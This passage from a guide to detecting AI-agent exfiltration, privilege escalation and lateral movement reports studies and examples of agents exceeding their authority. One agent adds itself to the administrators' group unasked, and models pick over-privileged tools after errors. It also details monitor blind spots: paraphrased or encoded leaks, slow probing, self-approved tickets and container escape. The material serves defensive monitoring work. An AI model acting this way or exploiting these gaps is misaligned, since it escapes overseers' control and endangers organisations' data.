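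Another detector reports steganography tools, which hide data inside files such as images. Three more look only for base64-encoded programs or scripts in a command's arguments. They would catch someone smuggling code in this way, but would probably miss a customer table sent out in base64. All of these detectors are still in Preview, and the overview gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

### Joining a read to a later send

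None of the five signals establishes theft on its own. *Parallax* (2026) gives the standard example, in which an agent reads a file of credentials, writes them into a web address and then requests that address. Each step is routine for an agent, since agents regularly read files, write text and request web pages.

An alert on every sensitive read would go off whenever the agent logged in to a test server, and an alert on every unapproved destination would go off whenever it installed an unfamiliar package. Requiring both, in order, removes many of these false alarms:

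alert if the agent has read sensitive data and later sends something to a destination not approved for that data

The order matters because a transfer that finished before the read can't contain what the agent read. The rule also requires the monitor to keep a record of the read, because the agent may not send anything until hours later.

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. One of their example rules is "Data read from .env must not reach the network", where .env is a file that often holds passwords and keys. Of the 1,361 rules they extracted, 16% depended on more than one event. Of those, 95% also required knowledge of the project or the current task, such as which files hold secrets, so a vendor can't supply them ready-made.

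The simplest way to implement the rule is to raise an alert if the agent sends anything to an unapproved destination within, say, ten minutes of a sensitive read. This raises a false alarm when the agent reads a key to log in to the test server and then looks something up on an unapproved documentation site. It also misses theft that happens slowly, such as when the agent copies a customer table to a temporary file and uploads it the next morning. A longer window catches more theft but raises more false alarms.

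A clock measures the wrong thing. The monitor needs to know whether the data that left came from the data that the agent read.

### Following the data

Data-flow tracking labels sensitive data at its source, passes the label to each copy, and checks it when the data is about to leave. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a monitor from Google DeepMind that does this for coding agents. Its labels, from least to most sensitive, are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret.

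In one example, the agent is allowed to read a company's inventory and upload status reports to GitHub, a code-sharing site, but must not send the inventory there.

1. The agent uploads a status report. The file is Public, so Tether allows the upload.
2. The agent copies the inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, but changes the report's label to Sensitive.
3. The agent runs exactly the same upload command as before, and Tether blocks it.

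Both uploads use the same program, file name and destination, and only the label differs. Copying the inventory through several temporary files first would make no difference, because each copy keeps the label. Waiting until the next morning would make no difference either.

In simplified form, the rule is:

allow an upload if the file and the agent's context are both Public, or if the destination is on the approved list

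The context is the text the model is currently working with. It has a label because the agent might write what it has read into an otherwise harmless message.

Tether finds out what a command does by running it in a disposable layer over the file system and holding its outgoing requests in a local proxy, a program that relays network traffic. System calls show which files each process read and wrote and which network address it contacted. The proxy shows the full web address and content of each request. Tether applies the rule to both the network address and the host name, so a forged name can't hide the real destination. If the rule permits everything the command did, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

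Encryption limits what the proxy can read, and so far Tether decrypts traffic only for the simulated services in its tests. *AgentSight* (2025) instead uses eBPF to intercept encrypted traffic while also observing system calls.

Even with both sources, a monitor can't reconstruct exactly which bytes went where. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a data flow between them, even if the script wrote only the date. This avoids missing real flows but causes some false alarms.

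Zheng and colleagues use eBPF inside the Linux kernel to track labels across processes, files and network connections. Their system therefore covers scripts that the agent writes and later runs, which a check on tool calls would miss. It increased the running time of agent tasks by 1.9% and that of compiling a kernel by up to 8.4%.

This overhead is low enough for everyday use. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes the overhead of existing data-flow methods as substantial, but that description applies to methods that run the model several times or track individual variables. Kernel labels add less overhead because they record that a process read a file without examining the content.

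### What Tether caught and what it stopped by mistake

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded agent runs from two benchmarks of software and system-administration work. Tether blocked all 344 attacks, which included tampering with protected files as well as exfiltration. It also stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%).

Most of those mistakes, 50 in all, concerned edits to protected files and had little to do with exfiltration. The other 24 runs make up 1.5% of the harmless ones. In 7 of them, the agent contacted a host that the task had not declared. In the remaining 17, it read files labelled Sensitive or Secret, typically through a text search of the whole disk. Such a search opens every file, and system calls don't show whether the agent used the contents.

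On the same runs, the language model that reviews commands in Claude Code's automatic mode caught 91.6% of attacks and stopped 9.7% of harmless runs with its default rules. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts, because the command line shows only that a script is about to run.

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action, which excludes background processes and database queries. Tether can block both outright, but this also blocks legitimate ones. The team also refined its rules against runs from the benchmarks, so a company will probably see more false alarms on unfamiliar work. Data-flow rules can't handle some of the runs outside the main test, because those require a language model to inspect content. The team put these at 28.2% of the runs outside the main test for one benchmark and 22.1% for the other.

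### When the data passes through the model

Copies between files are easy to trace. When the agent reads the inventory itself, the text enters the model's context, and system calls don't show whether the model summarises it, translates it or repeats one line of it much later.

Tether handles this problem by labelling the whole context. Once the agent has read a Sensitive file, Tether treats everything the agent composes afterwards as Sensitive, and its test policy has no rule for lowering the label. This is safe, but one careless read restricts the rest of the session.

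*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tracker meant to determine whether a particular output derives from a particular source. On TaintBench, a set of test cases labelled for such flows, 92.1% of the flows NeuroTaint reported were real, and it found 93.5% of the real ones. The corresponding figures for FIDES, an earlier tracker, were 50.5% and 54.0%. The flows NeuroTaint missed were mostly those where the agent passed on the meaning but not the wording, or carried information from one session to another. Its false alarms came mainly from outputs that shared a topic with the source or that the model could have written from prior knowledge.

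An attacker can ask the agent to paraphrase a document, so missing paraphrased text is a serious weakness when protecting documents. It matters less for passwords and keys, which are useless unless the agent reproduces them exactly. It therefore makes sense to keep the blunt rule for credentials, which few tasks need to quote, and to use finer tracking for ordinary internal documents.

The labels also help investigators after an incident. In *AOHP* (2026), an Android-based system for agents, the labels stay with private data as it is copied and transformed, and the system checks them when the data reaches an exit. The recorded path shows where the data came from, which exit it reached, and the steps in between.

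### Can a language model tell a theft from its harmless twin?

A company without labelled logs might ask a language model to read the logs instead. In *Can LLM Infer Risk Information From MCP Server System Logs?*, Fu, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this on 1,800 logs written by ten language models and covering nine kinds of threat, including exfiltration. To make the test difficult, they paired each of the 900 risky logs with a harmless one that had the same format and storyline, and neither log named the threat.

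The tested model had to answer a user's question with a tool connected through MCP, and each tool result came with a randomly chosen log. The model could continue the task or stop and issue a warning naming the threat. The test used 471 questions, and its logs were not in the training data.

The paired logs differed little. In one exfiltration pair, a user opens and edits the same confidential report in both logs. The risky log then records 157,857 bytes going to a host called "data-destination", while its twin records 1,650 bytes going to "research-library". A volume baseline like the one above would miss the theft, because 158 kB is tiny compared with 40 MB an hour. The twin is harmless only if the library was allowed to receive the data, and nothing in the log confirms that it was.

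Fu and colleagues tested ten large commercial models and five small open ones. The table shows some of the results. The error rates in the last two columns are calculated from the average counts they report.

| Model | Accuracy | Risky logs missed | Safe logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5 | 74% | 46% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 26% | 28% |
| Grok-4 | 56% | 0% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 49% | 81% | 11% |
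| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 83% | 20% | 14% |

Models with similar accuracy can make very different errors. Doubao-1.5 and GPT-5 have nearly the same accuracy, but Doubao-1.5 missed almost half of the threats and GPT-5 flagged more than a quarter of the safe logs. Grok-4 caught every threat, but it did so by flagging nearly every log. The commercial models' misses were concentrated in exfiltration, covert channels (leaks through side effects such as timing) and malicious code.

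The small Llama model did best after two rounds of training. The first trained it to imitate correct answers, which cut its misses to 19% but made it flag 62% of the safe logs. The second used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts, and its false alarms fell to 14%.

The test has limits. Language models wrote the logs, which had no connection to the tools that returned them. About half the logs were risky, a far higher share than any company would see. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

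*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result, using audit logs recorded on real Windows and Linux machines during simulated attacks. Exfiltration was the easiest of its four tasks. With condensed logs, GPT-5 found all seven thefts and raised 3 false alarms in about 76,000 log lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro also found all seven, with 37 false alarms, and Llama 4 Maverick found three.

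The difference probably comes from the comparisons the two teams used. Anand and colleagues asked specifically about exfiltration and supplied a short stretch of log around each attack, in which the other activity was mostly unrelated. Fu and colleagues compared each theft with a near-copy and asked about nine threats at once. A model can often pick out a theft from unrelated activity and still fail to distinguish it from a legitimate transfer of the same file. Seven thefts is also a very small sample.

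Anand and colleagues made their prompt clearer by mentioning cloud uploads, encrypted web transfers and compression before sending, and by excluding temporary files. This raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score, which combines the share of thefts found with the share of alarms that were correct, from 0.12 to 0.62. Some of this gain may not carry over to new logs, because the team studied false alarms from some of the test scenarios while rewriting the prompt.

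Across all four tasks, the models treated unusual file names and high-volume activity as more suspicious than they were. An agent that moves many oddly named files for a legitimate reason would show both signs.

### Does normal agent work look like theft?

If a monitor considers only volume and timing, an agent's normal work looks like data exfiltration. DTEX treats very heavy network activity from a single process as typical of agents, and caps the alerts so that they don't overwhelm the people reading them. Reading a sensitive file and then sending data out is even more common. If the model runs in a provider's cloud, the agent's runtime sends it the contents of the files that the agent reads, so nearly every sensitive read leads to a transfer out of the company. A monitor that flags this pattern in the runtime's own traffic will raise an alert nearly every time unless the provider is approved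 for that data.

Exfiltration mostly stops resembling harmless work once the monitor knows which data is labelled sensitive and which destinations are permitted. In the Tether test, the monitor stopped only 1.5% of harmless runs for reading sensitive data or contacting an undeclared host. Those runs were software and administration tasks, and the researchers had listed the permitted hosts beforehand. An agent doing open-ended web research would contact many more undeclared hosts.

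When a request names a recipient, a monitor can use destination and purpose to distinguish exfiltration from legitimate transfers well. If Dana asks an agent to send the test report to her team's folder and it also sends a copy to an unknown server, the monitor can raise an alert without examining the file.

They work less well when the data leaves through an approved service, such as a stranger's account at the company's own storage provider. The stranger holds the audit log for that account, so the company might be able to identify the account only from the proxy or the agent's own record. Messaging apps pose the same problem. DTEX warns that an agent that takes instructions through a personal Telegram or WhatsApp account opens a channel that bypasses a company's usual controls on outgoing data.

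The remedy is to approve a destination only for particular data and, where possible, for a particular account. Tether's test policy takes roughly this approach, restricting Secret data to local hosts and Sensitive data to local hosts and the application's own services. Under such a policy, approving a storage provider for test reports doesn't approve it for customer records.

Exfiltration is hardest to recognise when the agent uses the right account and is doing the task the user requested. For example, Dana asks her agent to file a public bug report, and a planted instruction makes it add a database password to the description. Dana requested a post to that site, so the monitor can't detect the leak from the destination or purpose. If the agent read the password from a labelled file, data-flow tracking can still stop the post. If the password was in an unlabelled log file, the monitor has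 to inspect the text of the post, and a search for known passwords misses the password if the agent encodes it.

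## Recognising privilege escalation

Privilege escalation often consists of an agent going beyond its task while staying within the rights of its account. A monitor that detects only access control breaches will therefore miss much of it.

### Three forms of escalation

*Exploiting a flaw* gives an agent rights that nobody meant it to have. For example, some old versions of sudo, the Linux program that runs a command as administrator, have bugs that let an ordinary account gain full control with a specially written command. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes vertical escalation, where an ordinary user gains administrator rights, from horizontal escalation, where one user gains access to another user's files. Known exploits are fairly easy to recognise because they require a particular kind of input to the flawed program.

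*Granting itself rights* means that the agent uses an administrative function as designed, for example to add its account to a group, give its cloud identity a broader role, or create an extra login key. The system permits the change because the account has the right to make it. The logs usually record exactly what changed, but not whether anyone wanted the change.

An agent can *use rights it already holds* for something outside its task without any change to its permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that connects to GitHub with a broad access token. The agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change data, in every repository that its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. The paper also cites a reported attack that exploited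 such excess access, in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents.

No permission check failed during that attack. A check compares the account, the operation and the object, but not the task, and the token covered the private repositories. The log therefore contains only permitted reads and writes, like those from any other day.

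This form is common with agents because operators usually grant access before they know what the agent will have to do. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) note in *Who Governs the Machine?* that when an agent's needs are unforeseen, operators must either grant too much access or let the agent fail. They also describe how grants approved separately on several systems can add up to access that nobody approved as a whole.

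Privilege escalation can also happen within a task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines "semantic privilege escalation" as a sequence of tool calls that the system authorises individually but whose combined effect exceeds the intended authorisation. Suppose an agent is allowed to edit a build script and start the build, which runs with credentials for the production database. The agent can read the database by adding one line to the script and starting the build, even though its own account has no access. A monitor that judges each call separately will miss the escalation because every call is authorised.

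The monitor should track what Parkinson and colleagues call an agent's *effective authority*, which is every operation the agent can cause on every resource, whether directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. In this example, that includes the production database, which a list of the account's permissions would omit.

### The confused deputy

The build server in that example is a confused deputy, a program led by someone without its rights to use them on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

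Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could update a statistics file there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. Hardy considers having the compiler check file names, but rejects this because some users may legitimately need to write to that directory, and the list of sensitive files keeps changing. His solution is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and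 he did not have one.

An AI agent is especially prone to this confusion. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, recommends viewing a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" because it does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Ji and colleagues tested this in a simulated smart home, where the owner's agent could open the front door and guests could only leave messages. A guest's message told the agent to open the door, and the owner then asked the agent to read the messages. They found the attack practical even against a model trained to resist such instructions. The same problem arises when an agent with few rights sends a request to an agent with many.

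In both the Tymshare incident and the smart home, the access log would show a permitted action by a permitted program. To detect the confusion, the monitor also has to record what prompted the action, such as the owner's request, a guest's message or another agent. Like Hardy's capabilities, a narrow token can prevent some of these cases. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a token limited to reading the one repository would have stopped the GitHub attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access.

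### Signals, and Google's detectors

Six signals are worth collecting. Each one also appears in ordinary work.

| Signal | Where the monitor finds it | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| A command runs as administrator | Process records | Installing a package that the user requested |
| A permission, group or role changes | Process and file events, cloud audit logs | Making a new script executable |
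| A new account or key appears | The same records, and the sign-in service | A database package that creates its own service account |
| The agent inspects its own rights | Command lines, cloud audit logs | Finding out why a command failed |
| Several denials, then a success | Kernel events, cloud audit logs | A person grants the access that the agent lacked |
| A process tries to leave its container | Kernel events, known exploit programs | An authorised security test |

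When an agent's request succeeds after several denials, the monitor should look at what happened in between. If an administrator granted the access, the case is probably harmless. If the agent changed the permission, it granted itself rights. If no permission changed, the agent may have switched to another credential or found a route that the access rules don't cover. The denied requests also show what the agent was trying to reach.

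Escaping a container is serious because containers on one machine normally share its kernel. A process that gets out may reach the host's files and the other containers. Escape doesn't always require a software flaw. An agent with access to the host's container service can often use it to start a new container with the host's disk attached, because the service runs with much greater rights than the agent.

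Google Cloud's detectors for hosted agents cover several of these signals. Three detect attempts to exploit known flaws, two in sudo and one in pkexec, a similar program. The flaws have catalogue numbers from 2019 and 2021, so the attempts should fail on an updated system. They still warrant an alert, because ordinary work is unlikely to produce the inputs these exploits need. A fourth detector reports attempts to use known techniques or programs to escape a container.

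A monitor needs more than a short list of old flaws to recognise privilege escalation. The *Systematic Survey* describes a test in which an agent running GPT-4, a model from 2023, exploited 87% of a set of flaws that were public but not yet patched. The monitor therefore also needs a rule that detects the result of an exploit, such as a process gaining administrator rights without going through sudo or another approved program.

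Google's other detectors for this category use cloud logs. One reports when an agent looks up the roles and permissions of its own account, and rates the finding Low if the request was authorised and High if it was not. This is a reasonable first sorting, since an agent may look up its rights to understand an error, while a refused lookup means it requested information it was not allowed to have. But "authorised" here means that the account had permission, not that the task required the lookup. An agent with excessive rights will therefore get the Low rating, even though it could do more damage.

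Another detector reports an agent that repeatedly triggers "permission denied" errors by attempting changes across several services, and rates this Medium. It doesn't require a later success, so a monitor has to check separately whether a later attempt succeeded. Four more detectors cover suspicious token generation, for example when an agent uses its service account (a program's account) to obtain an access token for a more privileged one. All four are rated Low by default, probably because legitimate automation uses the same functions. A company that sorts its alerts by default severity would therefore review a series of failed attempts before a token that actually gives the agent more rights.

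Google files container escape under Execution, the lookup of permissions under Discovery and the repeated denials under Initial Access. A monitor that copied Google's labels would therefore classify only seven of the ten detectors as privilege escalation.

### A requested installation and an unrequested group change

The details of this pair are illustrative. Dana's agent has its own account, and the machine's settings let it run two programs as administrator without a password, one to install packages and one to manage groups. The group program is allowed only because someone needed it during set-up.

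On Monday, Dana asks the agent to install the image library that her tests need, and the agent runs the package installer. On Tuesday, she asks it to find out why the build fails. The build can't write to a system folder, so the agent adds its own account to the administrators' group.

| Field in the record | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Install the image library | Find out why the build fails |
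| Approval of the command | Dana approved it | None |
| Account the command ran under | Administrator | Administrator |
| Result of the permission check | Allowed | Allowed |
| Object changed | One named package | The agent's own group membership |
| Preceding event | "Library not found" | "Permission denied" |
| Rights after the task | Unchanged | Full administrator rights |

The account and the result of the check are the same on both days, so a rule that uses only those two fields would flag both commands or neither. The request and the object changed are the most useful fields for telling the commands apart. An error came before each command, but only Tuesday's command removed the restriction that had caused it. If Dana had asked the agent to make itself an administrator, Tuesday's command would have been authorised and the monitor should not classify it as escalation.

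The group change also outlasts the task. On Linux, it normally takes effect at the account's next login, which gives the monitor a little time to reverse it. A package can also run its own scripts as administrator, so during an installation like Monday's, the monitor should follow the processes that the installer starts and check whether any of them create accounts or change groups unrelated to the package.

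Tuesday's behaviour is plausible. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated scenarios in which an agent could choose among six tools. All six could complete the task, but three had more power than the task needed. They then made the less powerful tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection.

Six of the eleven models chose a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios, before trying all the weaker ones. The rate ranged from below 4% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GPT-5.2 did so in 53 scenarios, and in 48 of those it first tried at least one weaker tool. So errors from weaker tools seem to matter more than any initial preference for power, at least for that model. The tools were simulated, and newer models may behave differently.

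None of Yang and colleagues' 544 scenarios involved an attacker, so a search for planted instructions would have found nothing. Ji and colleagues' threat model assumes that agents escalate only when an attacker prompts them to, and Yang and colleagues' results are good evidence against relying on that assumption in a monitor.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models and found that telling the agent how powerful each tool is reduced needless use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, however, it mainly delayed escalation until the agent had tried the ordinary tools. An error followed by a more powerful command therefore remains a useful signal.

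### How AIRGuard checks authority

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks, before each action runs, whether the task gives the agent authority for it. Under its rule, a document, web page or tool result may inform the agent, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise an action.

AIRGuard translates each proposed tool call into a common form that specifies the capability it uses, its target, its expected effect, and the material that most directly led the agent to propose it. It keeps a separate record of the agent's current authority: who granted it and to whom, which targets and capabilities it covers, when it expires, and how to handle an action it doesn't cover. The authority for a single step can be narrower than the authority for the task but never broader.

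An action within this authority that looks low-risk can go ahead, and AIRGuard may log it for later review. Otherwise AIRGuard can ask the user, inspect the action more closely, run it in a sandbox, quarantine it or block it. It also estimates the risk of sensitive actions, for example by reading a script before the agent runs it. This estimate can make the response stricter, but it can't authorise an action that lacks authority. AIRGuard also keeps a history so it can react to suspicious sequences, such as a configuration change followed by an attempt to make the change permanent.

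The rule would let Monday's installation by Dana's agent through because her request covers it. It would not let Tuesday's change to the administrators' group through, because the request to "find out why the build fails" does not cover it and the error message that led to it cannot grant authority.

Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on two benchmarks. AgentTrap has 50 harmless tasks and 91 attacks, most of them hidden in add-on instructions and scripts. DTAP-150 has 100 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones in areas such as finance, law and file management. The table gives percentages without AIRGuard, then with it.

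| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 → 3.3 | 88 → 84 |
| AgentTrap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3 → 5.5 | 88 → 84 |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2 → 8.8 | 94 → 90 |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7 → 9.9 | 94 → 94 |
| DTAP-150, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 → 6 | 94 → 76 |
| DTAP-150, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 → 1 | 90 → 72 |
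| DTAP-150, GPT-5.4-mini | 22 → 4 | 86 → 75 |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.3-codex | 27 → 3 | 90 → 78 |

AIRGuard reduced successful attacks in every row, but on DTAP-150 the agents also completed 11 to 18 percentage points fewer harmless tasks. Another defence, ARGUS, stopped about as many attacks on DTAP-150, but the agents completed only 52% to 60% of the harmless tasks. Privilege escalation is one of 16 kinds of attack in AgentTrap, so these figures don't show how well AIRGuard handles escalation specifically.

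Most of AIRGuard's reduction in successful attacks came from enforcement. Putting its policy in GPT-5.4-mini's prompt and relying on the model to follow it lowered the attack success rate on DTAP-150 only from 22% to 17%, while enforcing the policy lowered it to 4%.

The published case logs suggest that some of AIRGuard's protection was imprecise. In one case, an add-on contained a script that would insert a hidden note into a presentation. AIRGuard had granted the agent authority to read, write and respond, but not to run programs, so neither the script nor the rest of the task ran. In another, AIRGuard blocked the agent from reading a list of vendors but allowed it to read seven similar files. Both attacks failed, but a guard that withholds authority this broadly will also stop legitimate work, which probably explains part of the drop on DTAP-150. Qin and colleagues list narrower task authority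 among the improvements still needed.

With the two GPT models, 17 AgentTrap attacks got past AIRGuard, and in 11 of them AIRGuard did not classify the decisive action as risky. AIRGuard also has to see actions before they run, so it can't enforce anything if a tool server hides what it does or generated code runs outside the guard. In those cases, kernel events can still reveal a new administrator process if the process runs on a monitored machine.

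### Where the permitted scope comes from

All of this depends on knowing what the task permits, which a person has to write down or a program has to infer. Ji and colleagues define escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires, and acknowledge that this minimum is "often not known in advance". Their definition is also too strict for a monitor, because it would trigger an unwanted alert when an agent opened one unnecessary help file. A better standard is what the user would permit, though that is no easier to establish.

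Writing the scope down is more dependable where tasks are predictable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers tie permissions to the current task, decide which actions are out of scope, and check tool access beforehand so that attempts to escalate become visible. In SEAgent, Ji and colleagues' own system, operators label each agent, tool and database, and written policies define which paths between them are acceptable. None of the attacks in their benchmarks succeeded against it. But someone has to write the labels and policies, and a general-purpose agent will soon receive a request that they don't cover.

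*Inferring the scope* from the request avoids this work but introduces errors. Noyan (2026) measured these errors in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using 600 invented tasks from a fictional company, each labelled with the permissions it needed from a list of 15. RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained on 500 of the tasks, granted at least one unnecessary permission for 23% of the remaining 100 and withheld a necessary one for 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, granted unnecessary permissions for 42% of the test tasks and withheld necessary ones for 11%.

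An unneeded permission in a task's scope can hide an escalation, because the action will appear to be in scope, while a missing permission can cause a false alarm. If the 11% and 21% rates held for a team that runs 200 tasks a day, between 22 and 42 tasks a day would need a permission that the monitor treated as out of scope.

Changing the confidence threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a model fit for real use must leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a necessary permission and have a precision (roughly, the share of granted permissions that were correct) of at least 0.90. Neither model met this standard at any of the six threshold settings he tried. Even so, inference greatly narrowed the agents' access. Limits based on the employee's department removed 27.9% of the permissions, weighted by risk, and adding the trained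 model raised this to 84.4%. These figures include permissions removed by mistake.

An attacker who can influence the task description can widen the scope the monitor infers from it. The monitor should therefore infer scope from the user's own words, before the agent reads any outside content.

The scope may also have to change halfway through, when the agent discovers that the failing build needs a fix in a second repository. Parkinson and colleagues propose starting each agent with few rights and lending it more for a limited time, within bounds that the owner sets. They have not yet tested how well this works. Every extension would leave a request, an approval and an expiry date in the record, which would help a monitor. But the approval may not mean much if a person gives it out of habit. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of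 permission prompts.

The monitor should therefore store each permission with its source. There is a good case for blocking an action that exceeds a limit the agent's owner wrote down. A limit that a model inferred may be wrong, so the monitor should ask the user before treating an action that exceeds it as escalation.

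## Recognising lateral movement

An agent can move laterally without gaining new rights, and a single login rarely reveals the movement. Detecting it requires data on which agent logged in, which systems that agent usually accesses, and which systems it needs for its current task.

### The access graph

The monitor can store this information as a graph. The nodes are agent identities, hosts, accounts and services, and the monitor adds an edge, or link, whenever an agent contacts another node. With each edge it stores the credential the agent used, the machine the agent was running on, the result, the time and the task. After a month, the graph might link Dana's coding agent to a package server, a code repository, a test server and the team's cloud storage.

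The scope of a task is the set of edges it permits, which is separate from the baseline. Lateral movement is an edge to another system or account outside that scope. Because tasks change, new edges are often in scope, and old ones can be out of scope. Suppose Dana's agent spent last week repairing the test database and logs in to it again today while correcting a help page. That login is lateral movement even though it is in the baseline, because today's task doesn't cover it.

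Edges also form paths: if the test server stores a key to a cloud account, an agent that logs in to the server is one step away from everything in that account. The monitor can follow stored credentials and permissions outward from each newly reached host and rank the contact by what the agent could reach from there. A first contact with a deployment server that can change every production machine deserves more attention than a first contact with a printer.

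It is less clear how much the agent's own history helps when a language model reads the logs. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) tested this on people's accounts. The system splits each user's log into short windows and, for each one, finds the three most similar earlier windows from the same user. A language model compares the current window with the earlier ones and fills in a list of risk indicators. A second model then reads the indicators in order and decides whether they show an attack. Every version beat the previous best system of this kind on two benchmarks, one of insider threats and one of network intrusions. But the user's history mainly helped the weaker model, and the stronger one did about as well without it.

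The intrusion benchmark was too easy because its input labelled which connections went to the attacker's known control servers. A model given that label needs little history, but a real monitor would not have the label. More than a third of the windows the models judged were malicious, so the reported precision is a poor guide to precision at a company where almost none are.

### How lateral movement changes the graph

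*A first contact with an internal host* is a single new edge, which the monitor can detect from connection events. Agents make such contacts whenever they start a new project. Containers and cloud machines may also get a new address each time they restart, so the monitor should identify hosts by name or role to avoid reporting a known host as new.

*Port scanning* adds many edges in a short time. A port is a numbered entry point where a host accepts connections for one service. A horizontal scan tries the same port on many hosts, for example to find every database server, and a vertical scan tries many ports on one host. Most attempts in a scan fail, so the monitor has to record failed connections as well as successful ones. Development tools often try several ports on their own machine to find a free one, and those attempts are not evidence of lateral movement.

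*A credential used from a new place* links a familiar account to an unfamiliar machine. For an agent, the place that matters is the machine or container it runs in. If the deployment key is normally used only on the build server and is then used to log in from Dana's laptop, a person or a program has probably copied it. Rules written for people tend to compare geographic locations instead, and raise an alert when one account signs in from two distant cities within an hour. If Dana shared an account with an agent running in a distant data centre, their sign-ins would trigger that alert every day.

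A remote session lets the agent run commands on another host, but each host has its own process tree. If an agent on a laptop logs in to a test server, its new shell descends from the server's login program, and the server's process tree doesn't show the laptop. The monitor can link the two trees through the network connection, because both machines can record the same pair of addresses and port numbers at the same time. This fails if a device between them rewrites the addresses.

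*A call to another project or tenant* crosses a boundary inside a cloud service. A project is a part of a company's cloud account with its own resources and permissions, and a tenant is one customer's section of a shared service. Teams that share data make such calls routinely, so the monitor needs a list of projects that normally exchange calls.

*Passing work to a better-connected agent* can hide the movement. Suppose Dana's coding agent can't reach production but can send requests to a deployment agent that can. If it asks the deployment agent to run a script there, the production log shows only the deployment agent doing something its account permits. This is the confused deputy problem again, with an agent in place of the compiler. The monitor needs an edge between the two agents, and each handover has to carry the ID of Dana's request. The monitor can then compare the final action with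 what Dana asked for, rather than with everything the deployment agent is allowed to do.

### Fourteen new hosts in ten minutes

The figures in this example are illustrative. Over 30 days, Dana's agent contacts six internal hosts. The next day, while investigating a failing build, it tries to connect to 14 hosts it has never contacted before, all within ten minutes, and 11 refuse the connection.

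The robust z-score fails here because most days had no first contacts. A count works better. The agent made more than twice as many first contacts in ten minutes as in the whole previous month, and a rule such as "more than five first contacts in ten minutes" would catch this burst.

Unlike the count, refusals help distinguish an agent that is guessing at hosts, which meets many closed ports, from one that works from a correct list, which usually finds them open. A rejected login is more serious than a refused network connection because it means the agent tried a credential. The laptop's kernel events show the refused connection, but the monitor may need the other host's login records to see the rejected login.

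The three hosts that accepted connections matter most. If the agent closed each connection immediately, it was looking for open services, and the monitor should watch what the agent does next. If the agent logged in and ran commands, it has moved to those hosts, and the monitor needs the hosts' records to follow it further.

Suppose Dana had instead asked the agent to install a log collector on 14 new servers. The agent would again contact 14 unfamiliar hosts in ten minutes, so the rule would again raise an alert.

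| Field in the record | Failing build | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| New hosts in ten minutes | 14 | 14 |
| Refused connections | 11 | 0 |
| Ports tried on each host | Several | One |
| Credential | Dana's personal key | A key issued for this deployment |
| Commands after a login | A search for stored keys | Copy one package, restart one service |
| Hosts named in an approved change ticket | 0 | 14 |

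Several of these fields could be different in a legitimate deployment. For example, if most of the new servers were still starting up, they would refuse the connection too. The change ticket, a record of a planned change and its approval, is more dependable because it lists the hosts, the time window, the agent that will do the work and the person who approved the change. The monitor examines any hosts the agent contacted that are not on the ticket.

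This subtraction also finds an extra host among the expected ones. If the agent contacts 15 new servers during the deployment and one of them is the payroll database, subtracting the 14 expected servers leaves only that database. A monitor that muted first-contact alerts during deployments would miss it.

An agent that can open and approve its own tickets can authorise its own movement, so the monitor should accept only tickets that somebody else approved before the agent first contacted the host. If a ticket names a group, such as "all web servers", the monitor should record the group's members at the time of approval. Otherwise, an agent could widen the ticket's scope by adding a host to the group. Where a company doesn't use tickets, the monitor can use the user's request instead if it names the hosts.

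An agent could try one new host a day without triggering the ten-minute rule. A second count over 30 days would show 14 new hosts after two weeks, compared with six in the previous month.

### How agents reached Hugging Face

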